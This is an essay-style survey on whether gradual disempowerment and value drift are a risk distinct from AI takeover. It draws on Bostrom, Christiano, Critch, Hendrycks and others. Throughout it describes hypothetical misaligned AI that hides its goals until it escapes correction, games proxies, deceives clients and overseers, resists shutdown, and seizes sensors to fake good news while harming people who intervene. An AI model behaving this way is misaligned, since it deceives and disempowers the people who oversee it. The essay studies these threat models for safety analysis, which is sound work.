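# Whether a future shaped by processes out of touch with human values is a distinct catastrophic risk from AI takeover

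## What is being claimed, and what would make it a separate risk?

Most research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that escape human control and act against people. A smaller body of work, which grew quickly after 2024, describes another route to a bad future. Economic competition, automated institutions and cultural change could move society away from what people value, even if no AI system or person plans it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate risk. Sceptics see it as a mix of familiar ones, such as AI with the wrong goals, power becoming concentrated in a few people, and ordinary cultural drift.

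In the familiar story of AI takeover, a company trains a system that outperforms people at almost everything, but training leaves it with a goal slightly different from the one its makers wanted. People would correct the system if they noticed, so it behaves well until it has copied itself, gathered money and computing power, and no longer needs anyone's permission. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such stories for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. The paper argues that AI well above human level will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that building such a system would therefore be lethally dangerous.

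The other story has no such turning point, and no AI system in it deceives anyone or disobeys an instruction. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells it roughly like this. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt them too. Politicians take on AI advisers and win elections. The early adopters feel no loss, since they are doing better than before. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI's strategy was better. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Media companies use AI to make increasingly addictive material, and audiences' tastes shift with it. The systems were optimising for proxies of success all along, and by the time these proxies have clearly diverged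 from what is good for people, people have little influence left.

The story of the escaping system is a case of AI takeover, in which AI systems seek and gain control of the future against the will of the people they displace. Takeover depends on power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep control over people and resources beyond what the assigned task calls for. Many theorists expect power-seeking from a wide range of goals, including harmless ones, because staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any objective (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). In an early example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

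The story of the trading firm and the board involves both gradual disempowerment and value drift, which writers often conflate. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in them. The loss is relative if people stay well off but hold a shrinking share of influence, and absolute if they can no longer secure even basic needs. Value drift is a lasting change, which nobody chose as a whole, in the values that steer society or in how closely outcomes track them. For example, a culture can come to prize status over friendship. Values can also drift in this sense without anyone changing their mind, as when people prize friendship as much as ever but automated firms and agencies, run to meet other targets, leave less and less room for it.

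Much of the dispute concerns intent alignment, the condition in which an AI system tries to do what its operator wants. A system can meet this condition without serving humanity's considered interests. For example, a video company's intent-aligned system will try to raise viewing hours if the company wants that, and the company may want it mainly because its competitors are trying to raise theirs. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and former team lead at the AI company Anthropic, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals.

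An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Whether a slow process can be one depends partly on the definition. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and sets aside combinations of events that are bad in sum. Read strictly, that usage excludes the second story by definition. It seems better to go by permanence than by speed, as Bostrom did when he defined existential risks as those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classes even a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided that it ends. A century of bad culture and unresponsive government would therefore not be an existential catastrophe unless it led to lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible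 to change.

### Lost influence and lost value

In the best-known statement of the worry, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the systems they depend on in an effectively irreversible way. They treat the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, which assumes that a future people do not steer will be a bad one. That assumption may well be true, but it is not true by definition, because people could lose influence and still get a good future, or keep it and get a bad one.

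People might lose influence and still do well. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions of disempowerment could look like utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day decide to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. The existential risk entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, quotes a similar view: it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if people merged with intelligent machines or were replaced by them through their own choice, though it might be if the new beings' lives were far worse than human ones. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake, because human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

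People might also keep control and choose badly. Bostrom describes a stable, human-run world government, perhaps based on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that decides to realise only a small part of the good that was possible. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) caution that a future under greater human control is not necessarily more desirable than one shaped by competition, since much depends on whose values win and how widely others share them.

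Part of the confusion comes from the word "control", which writers on the subject rarely define, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They propose that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Commanding other things is a means to this but does not guarantee it. A farmer who cannot cook, for example, stays hungry even after a great harvest. On their definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. People could also keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directing the machines that deliver it.

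The two parts of that definition help with the benevolent-manager case. A population that AI systems serve superbly is getting its goals, but it may no longer be able to set or revise them. A society that has lost this ability cannot correct an early mistake about what it wanted. This is probably the best reason to treat lost influence as a warning sign, even for someone who thinks only outcomes matter, but it doesn't show that lost influence is itself the catastrophe.

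### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's 2002 paper put slow existential risks in their own category, "whimpers". In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a world that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, later developed scenarios in which the interactions of many automated firms cause the harm. Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 survey has a section on the topic, "The values that steer humanity's future". Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 paper compared the usual "decisive" picture of AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues named the idea "gradual disempowerment" and explained why institutions might stop serving people they no longer need. They presented the work that July at the International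 Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, dated 19 October, quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Four days earlier, Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, had argued that the unreliability of current AI agents protects against sudden takeover for now, and that people rebuilding their work around AI was a greater worry than "a rebellion".

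Bostrom's scheme has four categories. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humanity survives but never reaches "posthumanity", his term for a later stage with far more capable technology. A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things people value have disappeared or barely survive. His leading example is evolutionary development that erodes humanity's core values. A badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone is a bang. One that takes over and imposes faulty goals is a shriek, as is a world ruled by the small group that controlled the first superintelligence.

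Takeover, concentration of power and value drift thus had separate entries more than twenty years ago. But the scheme sorts futures by how they end, with little regard to their causes, so the badly programmed superintelligence can appear in two places. It also sets the whimper in a distant future of uploaded minds and space colonisation, and the selection it describes does not specifically require AI. Later writers added a near-term mechanism, in which machines take over the work that now gives people influence over their societies.

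Clarke and Whittlestone classified the same dangers differently, though neither classification is mistaken. They grouped misaligned AI that takes control with "value erosion" from competition, as two ways humanity could lose its chance to shape the future. They called the erosion concern "less explored" and noted that it could leave humanity more powerless without any explicit loss of control to AI systems. They put rule by a small group in a separate section on power and inequality.

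### Four tests

The classifications can differ because "the same risk" is ambiguous. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Arson and faulty wiring are different risks when classified by cause, but the same risk when classified by outcome, since both burn down houses. They also share some remedies, such as sprinklers, but not others. Anyone who claims that value drift is distinct from AI takeover therefore has to specify how it is distinct, and four questions cover the differences that matter here.

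1. The cause test: does the harm come about although nobody, human or machine, aims at control?
2. The alignment test: does the danger survive if AI systems are intent-aligned?
3. The outcome test: does the world end up somewhere different from where an AI takeover, a human power grab or ordinary cultural change would leave it?
4. The remedy test: does prevention call for measures that work on the known risks would not supply anyway?

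The cause test is the easiest to pass. It distinguishes the second story from a takeover or a coup, both of which need someone or something that wants power, but not from ordinary cultural change. Farming displaced hunting and gathering over much of the world, and industry displaced older ways of life, without anyone aiming at the overall result.

The alignment test is harder to pass, and the result depends on how much alignment one assumes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers the problem major even in worlds that would otherwise have survived the faster dangers, including failed alignment. Davidson finds the threat most distinctive in an intermediate case, where AI systems do not seek power but remain persistently somewhat misaligned, such as by not being fully truthful or by poorly representing the interests of the people they act for. This case passes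 the cause test but fails the alignment test, so whether it counts as a new risk depends on whether one classifies risks by cause or treats misalignment as one broad problem.

The outcome test mostly concerns who holds power at the end. Suppose the owners of AI systems and a few senior officials keep their influence while everyone else gradually loses theirs. Davidson thinks this is much more plausible than the disempowerment of all humans, and notes that the mechanism differs sharply from a coup. The elite lets markets, competition and cultural change disempower everyone else, without having to seize power itself. This scenario passes the cause test and could occur even with perfectly obedient machines, but it leads to concentrated power, in which a few people control everyone else and AI systems serve those few.

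Remedies do not correspond neatly to causes or outcomes either. The proposals of Kulveit and colleagues, as 80,000 Hours lists them, include metrics for human and AI influence, progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive, and research on keeping whole societies aligned with human values. Training a model not to seek power would provide none of these. But the same list includes stronger democratic processes, which would also help against a human power grab, and AI systems that people can understand, which would help against a takeover. The risk therefore looks likely to partly meet the test of needing separate remedies, and the extent depends on which measures turn out to work.

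The list leaves out likelihood, though it often enters the argument. Davidson denies that gradual disempowerment is an important "sui generis" (separate) risk, arguing that no version of it meets three conditions together: it does not rely crucially on misalignment, it disempowers all humans rather than most, and it is about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. The first condition is close to the alignment test, and the second is a strict form of the outcome test. The third bears on how much attention a risk deserves, since a risk can be distinct and still too improbable to worry about. Davidson accepts that the mechanism is new but rejects its importance as a separate threat, so a yes or no to "is it distinct?" would not capture this position.

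When the tests give different answers, which one should count most depends on what the classification is for. A forecaster adding up the chances of various catastrophes needs to know whether the outcomes overlap, to avoid counting the same bad future twice. A research funder can accept overlapping outcomes and will care far more about the remedy test.

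## Can competition alone select against what people value?

The simplest explanation of how a bad future could arise without anyone planning it comes from evolutionary theory. Under selection pressure, whatever grows or spreads faster makes up a rising share of the whole, whether or not it is good. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and companies meet them about as well as animals do. Companies differ in how they treat staff and customers, keep most of their habits from year to year, and grow at different rates. If the fastest-growing companies are those that spend least on something people value, that thing's share of the economy will shrink, even if every manager regrets it.

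Selection can also spread things people like. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of web browsers. Chrome spread because users preferred its features, people stopped using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. The three conditions therefore guarantee only that some variants will spread at the expense of others. Whether this leaves people worse off depends on which traits help variants spread.

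### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose one group holds 1% of all resources and everyone else holds 99%, but the small group's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster. The majority might spend an extra 2% of its wealth each year on leisure and caring for the old, while the minority reinvests everything. With continuous compounding, the ratio of minority to majority wealth starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(0.02t) over t years. The minority holds half of the total when that factor reaches 99, which takes ln 99 ÷ 0.02, or about 230 years. With a 20-point advantage, it takes about 23 years.

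At the 2-point advantage, a group that began with 0.1% instead of 1% would need about 345 years to reach a 50% share, only 115 years more. The share grows slowly at first because it rises at a rate of s·x(1 − x), where s is the growth advantage and x is the minority's share. For a minority that starts at 1%, this is about 0.02 percentage points a year at the start and half a point a year when its share is 50%. The minority still holds only about 7% after a century, but about 80% after three.

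The model is a special case of the Price equation, a general result in evolutionary theory. The equation divides the change in a trait's average value in a population into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. The other is any change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next, which the model sets to zero.

The majority need not become poor. If its wealth grows by 3% a year, it will be nearly a thousand times richer by the time it loses its lead. In the terms used earlier, its disempowerment is relative and need not become absolute.

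The model depends on several strong assumptions. The growth gap must persist for centuries, and resources must keep expanding fast enough to allow it. Members of one group must never join or imitate the other. The groups must not rob or tax each other, and no government can change the rules. The most important assumption is that the things people value reduce growth.

### Bostrom's two futures

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives reasons why competition alone might select against what people value. It challenges the "Panglossian" belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good because it has produced minds and civilisation so far. Its two scenarios assume that people can upload their minds by scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer.

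In the first, uploaded people start to outsource mental work. Someone who needs arithmetic only occasionally hires an arithmetic module, and later hires others to choose words and make personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so standardisation spreads. More efficient rivals gradually displace people who insist on doing their own thinking. Eventually the economy may consist of very intelligent structures with nobody conscious in them. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which people value only for what they do for human beings. A world made up entirely of such structures could be rich and technologically advanced without anyone there to benefit.

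The workers in the second scenario remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, friendship, games and love helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help in a later economy. The fittest life there could be endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Two centuries of economic growth have given people more leisure, which is a natural objection to the claim that competition selects against what people value. Bostrom replies that human desires have not yet evolved to fit modern conditions. If they had, people would want as many descendants as possible and would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Human reproduction is also slow, so economies have been able to outgrow populations. Uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Unless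 something limited the copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, because even expansion into space at the speed of light could not keep up with exponential population growth.

Bostrom also doubts that play and art would survive as displays that only a fit individual can sustain, like the peacock's tail. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly would verify its qualities with fewer resources, and many extravagant displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, have little value in themselves.

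People who keep their consciousness and their pastimes might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth falls towards zero, as in the growth model. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster as well, because the resources taken by others could have supported worthwhile lives. His judgment depends on comparing the future with what it could have been. Someone who mainly cares how existing people fare might accept a small share of an enormous total.

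Bostrom considers two remedies. The first, preventing ruthless types from arising, would fail because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. The second is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the valued kind. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would continue between countries. It might even abandon the policy early because it expected to lose. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code able to enforce itself. The conclusion is conditional, as Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is the default. He also warns that a singleton might make permanent global oppression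 more likely.

### From firms to AI systems

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument that doesn't involve uploads. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) starts from the familiar worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety. The same reasoning applies to anything else that reduces performance. If protecting privacy puts a company at a disadvantage, intense competition will push it to stop. Dafoe calls this "value erosion" and warns that it could eventually lock in bad values.

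Dafoe's later handbook chapter, *AI Governance* (2022), gives a political example. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a congressional hearing included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, which made a foreign rival a reason to leave a domestic problem alone. Competition can change what groups do without bankrupting any of them. Dafoe explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that groups under pressure from a fitter rival either adopt its methods or lose their resources to it. Imitation could therefore spread a practice much faster than the growth model implies.

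Competition does not always work against values. Parents pay extra for safe cars, so carmakers advertise safety. Competition erodes a value only when neither customers, voters nor rivals reward it enough to make up for the disadvantage of upholding it.

Dafoe also addresses the objection that technology and competition have on the whole been good for people, and suggests that the gains after the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more valuable and states needed educated, cooperative citizens. AI could remove both conditions. Earlier upheavals such as the adoption of farming did not obviously improve people's lives. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge (2025) raises a different form of the objection, tracing human values themselves to competition for scarce resources. If evolution produced love and fairness once, it might do so again. But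 humans developed these values among creatures of roughly equal strength who needed one another, so the human case gives little assurance about competition among very unequal parties.

Hendrycks applies the three conditions to AI systems themselves. Companies will run many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and the more useful designs will spread. Suppose one firm tells its system never to break the law, while a competitor tells its own "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system has more options and will on average earn more, so other firms copy it. Systems that are awkward to switch off also tend to stay in use. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, people lose influence over later systems. Hendrycks expects that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

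Hendrycks argues that the result is "selfish" AI, meaning AI that spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Selfish people still need other people, which restrains them, but advanced AI systems might eventually manage without humans. One careful developer cannot prevent this, because less scrupulous developers will build systems that outcompete the careful one's.

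Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, whereas the learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable and much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance, which supports Dafoe's point but doesn't show that AI systems become selfish.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute that further step in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, arguing that developers can choose obedient systems, even in a ruthless market, just as breeders chose docile animals. They do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human direction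 would be dangerous.

The comparison with domestication seems a good answer to Hendrycks but does not resolve Dafoe's worry, because the people choosing the traits are themselves competing. An obedient AI workforce would serve a callous firm as readily as a decent one. Hendrycks offers a new explanation of how power-seeking AI could come about, one that does not depend on the usual claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power. According to Boudry in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that claim rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. But Hendrycks's scenario still ends with AI systems acting against people, as in the familiar account of AI takeover. The value erosion that worries Dafoe can happen even if AI systems never act against people, which makes it the better candidate for a separate risk.

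### Competing now and spending later

In the growth model, the 2-point gap arose because the majority spent money on what it valued while the minority reinvested everything. A majority that cared about the distant future could also reinvest everything and spend its wealth later, which would close the gap and keep the minority at 1%.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states this reply in general form. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Such influence is useful for almost any purpose, so people could acquire it first and decide later what to do with it. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain board games where an extra move never hurts. If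 the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. Christiano explained in the comments that the assumption was made for the sake of argument, and that making it true was a research goal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who cannot fight well can still protect their children by hiring a security guard. Humans could likewise become useless as workers while AI systems competed on their behalf and brought back resources for them to enjoy. Even if machines will outperform people at every job, it does not follow that human values will lose out.

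Space settlement is a hard test for the reply, because the competition could last for billions of years. One civilisation might want to fill the galaxies with happy lives and another only to expand, with both sending out self-replicating probes. The first must add instructions for what to do once expansion ends, but these would take up a tiny fraction of the data its probes must carry anyway. If the extra load slowed its probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Chance factors such as the spacing of stars would make a much bigger difference.

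How much a handicap matters depends on how long the race lasts. With unlimited time and space, even this one would eventually decide the outcome. But the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has an end. Small handicaps also matter little in short races on Earth. In the growth model, a minority with an advantage of only 0.1 percentage points would grow from 1% to about 1.1% in a century.

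If the reply works, selection does not by itself remove good values, and Bostrom's singleton is unnecessary. Patient people could keep their share in an ordinary competitive world if they were able to wait, had helpers that served their values as effectively as rivals' helpers served theirs, and were reasonably safe from attack.

### Where the reply fails

Many things people value cannot be postponed. A child needs care now, and people can enjoy leisure only while they are alive. Moral rules also apply in the present, so someone who refuses to lie must refuse even when a rival is lying to win a contract. How much such commitments matter competitively depends on how much they slow growth. If they slow it by 2 percentage points a year, the 1% minority reaches half in 230 years, as before, but at 0.1 points it needs about 4,600 years. A society could therefore sustain some present spending for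 a long time, but it could not keep up with rivals that consumed almost nothing if it consumed a large part of its income, as most people now do.

Competition would reward patience, which is itself a value. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but describes this as a one-time advantage for patient AI systems. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai objects that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value, particularly if they would have cared more about the long term after reflection. This failure matters most to whether the risk is separate from AI takeover, because it remains even if every AI system does exactly what its operator wants.

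Competition can also select against values that are hard to delegate to AI. Carlsmith notes that it may be easier to train a system to increase clicks than to increase something as hard to measure as goodness, which would give people who want clicks an advantage. Wei Dai adds that people make strategic mistakes and may not understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. An AI that defers to its user's narrow wishes will repeat those mistakes, but one that plans far beyond the user's understanding is harder to supervise. Christiano answers that people could ask for something broad, such as influence they can use later, and let a very capable assistant work out how to get it. This would require much of what alignment research is trying to achieve, so the risk is largely part of the known problem of misaligned AI. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources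 to some unaligned system that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

Waiting is also no use if the values change before anyone acts on them. Computers can copy data almost perfectly, but minds also change through learning and contact with others. Bostrom suggests that uploads might appoint a trusted copy with the power to reverse changes they would not have approved of beforehand. Such precautions take resources, and a group that does not care what its descendants value can skip them. Free-riding is another problem. A million people may all want worthwhile lives to exist in the far future, yet each may leave it to the others to make that happen.

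Conflict also undermines the reply. Savings are only as safe as the property rights that protect them, and a patient group with a large reserve makes an attractive target. A rival made of software can threaten people's fragile bodies and may have no such weakness itself. A group that matches an enemy's strategy may preserve its share of the total while destroying much of that total. Dafoe discusses a standard model in which two rational rivals keep raising the risk until one gives way, and each loses on average a third of what the prize is worth. If leaders considered the prize as important as avoiding nuclear war, they might accept up to a 33% chance of one. Real leaders can be overconfident or badly informed, so they could do worse.

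Carlsmith separates wasteful contests of this kind from a deeper conflict of values. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so both would benefit from an enforceable agreement, even if it is hard to reach. But "locusts", Carlsmith's name for agents that only want to grow and consume as fast as possible, have nothing to gain from agreeing to slow down. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. How much they could take depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives defence about an 80% chance, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. These are guesses about physics and warfare that nobody can test yet. If attack does have the advantage, the remaining option is to prevent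 locusts from arising or to restrain them by force. That is again a reason for Bostrom's singleton, which risks permanent oppression.

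## What happens when AI systems pursue targets that only approximate what people want?

Delegating to AI lets people keep up with ruthless competitors only if the AI systems pursue what people want, but it is much easier to train them to pursue what people can measure. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe caused by this difference. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for can't use this method, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Similarly, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live well.

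Machine learning finds strategies by trying a vast number of them and keeping those that score best, so it helps most where a score is easy to obtain. Institutions already tend to favour measurable goals, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency. Companies, police forces and legislatures would use their new systems to pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about.

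A proxy that works well under light optimization can fail under heavy optimization. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police receive 500 complaints. If the police prevent a tenth of the crimes, complaints fall to 450. If they instead make the complaint form so tedious that only 30% of victims fill it in, complaints fall to 300, though the city is no safer. A police chief might not think of this or might be ashamed to do it, but a system that searches thousands of policies for the one that produces the fewest complaints will probably find it.

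In Christiano's account, people at first notice when systems game a measure, and they improve the measure or ban the practice. Over time the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct by thinking about them, so people automate the corrections, and the automated correctors also need a measurable target. Eventually millions of systems work against any large correction because it would lower their scores.

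Life in this world may be comfortable for a long time. Companies' profits grow, increasingly because they manipulate customers and capture regulators. Investors own more on paper, and their advisers persuade them that their money is having an effect. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they really are getting richer, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether the systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Value drift occurs without anyone's own values changing, because by the time civilisation spreads to other stars, current human values are one influence among many, and "not even a particularly strong one".

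### From drift to breakdown

The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through many ways of reasoning, and some of them may aim at influence for its own sake. Developers would find these hard to spot, because doing the assigned task well is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behaviour can make matters worse if they reward systems for looking good. In his scenario, such systems stay useful and apparently harmless until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and people can no longer remove the systems that remain. People could also lose control without bloodshed, for example if military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

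This second scenario is an AI takeover by many systems. The first is more relevant to whether there is a separate risk, because no system in it needs to seek power. It passes the cause test, but Christiano's version fails the alignment test, because he presents both scenarios as the main problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". The two scenarios are also hard to separate. Christiano sees no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all, and he added in later discussion that the slow scenario may end abruptly. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the catastrophe he considers most likely begins with AI systems that already run warehouses, write most code and make most trades, so comfortable dependence on AI could be a stage on the way to takeover.

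### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on the trade between AI systems rather than the systems themselves. In Critch's story, software companies start to sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without their involvement. Firms that don't automate their management fall behind competitors that do, so nearly every industry automates it, sometimes up to the chief executive.

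The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Some supply materials, others provide construction or utilities, and precision manufacturers use robots to build almost anything from these inputs. Critch calls this group the production web, and it needs nothing from outside firms. One member develops an engineering version of the assistant that can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, almost all human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

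Each firm now roughly maximises production in its own industry. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm in court. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors no payment trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure they aren't serving people, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

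Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones relax their rules or decline. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when someone disturbs a part of it, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who fills each role. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people take the lead, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Keeping one friend away from the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch argues that shutting down or retraining one company's AI may likewise achieve little, because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster.

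Military deterrence is another of Critch's examples. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each promises to annihilate the other in response. A false alarm kills everyone, whether a machine launches the weapons or an official does so on the machine's advice. Better detectors would reduce the danger, and so would a relationship that relied less on threats.

The repeated endings illustrate Critch's claim but are not evidence for it, because every version of the production web assumes competitive pressure that nobody manages to limit. The more easily governments and firms could limit that pressure, the less robust the process would be.

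### Are the systems at fault, or the way they interact?

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), published a week after Critch's post, describes a similar scenario but gives a different diagnosis. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the target used in training is the right one, not whether the system learns to pursue it. People in the story can no longer directly judge the factories, investments and weapons that AI systems design, so they judge them by results, which can look good even when something has gone wrong. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has corrupted the communications so that everything still looks fine.

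In Christiano's scenario, developers respond sensibly by penalising systems for anything that later turns out to be fraud, auditing the auditors, and installing many more cameras. These repairs work for years, but machines come to build and maintain the cameras too. Eventually the systems, whose only aim is to make things look good, seize the sensors, replace the data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This is not his forecast, since it assumes that alignment is harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently than he expects.

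In both stories, people can't understand an economic boom, and rivalry stops any country from halting it alone. Christiano argues that every machine in his story is misaligned. In his view, the financial adviser could foresee that the client would object and bought into the scheme anyway, whereas an aligned system would have explained the danger. If he is right, the natural remedy is to build systems that really try to help. Critch agrees that this is necessary but would put more effort into reducing competitive pressure and helping firms and states agree on limits.

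In their exchange after Critch's post, Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. Critch replied that the board would have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. In this scenario, every board wants the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment.

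Part of the dispute is about the word "alignment". Critch objects to treating alignment as all or nothing, and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But small failures add up like this only if they compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano is willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but does not think this case is anywhere near the borderline.

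They also disagree about how much looking after people would put a group at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano thinks the disadvantage would be very small because it takes so few resources. He estimates that if the average saver puts aside 99% of income and one group only 95%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third.) Critch agrees that the long-run disadvantage is tiny, but expects firms and cultures that ignore human values to gain a larger advantage early on. He sees at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind ends in extinction this century.

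Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the production web as written. In Critch's text, the firms have opaque "true objectives" that training has shaped for productivity, and it's hard to see why machines that served their owners would let those owners run out of water. But Critch does explain why people would hand an economy to such machines. The researcher Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, agreed that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give badly aligned systems so much freedom. The production web is therefore more convincing as an account of how misaligned AI could gain control of an economy than as a case of harm from aligned AI, which would need a separate argument.

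### Would people put up with bad targets?

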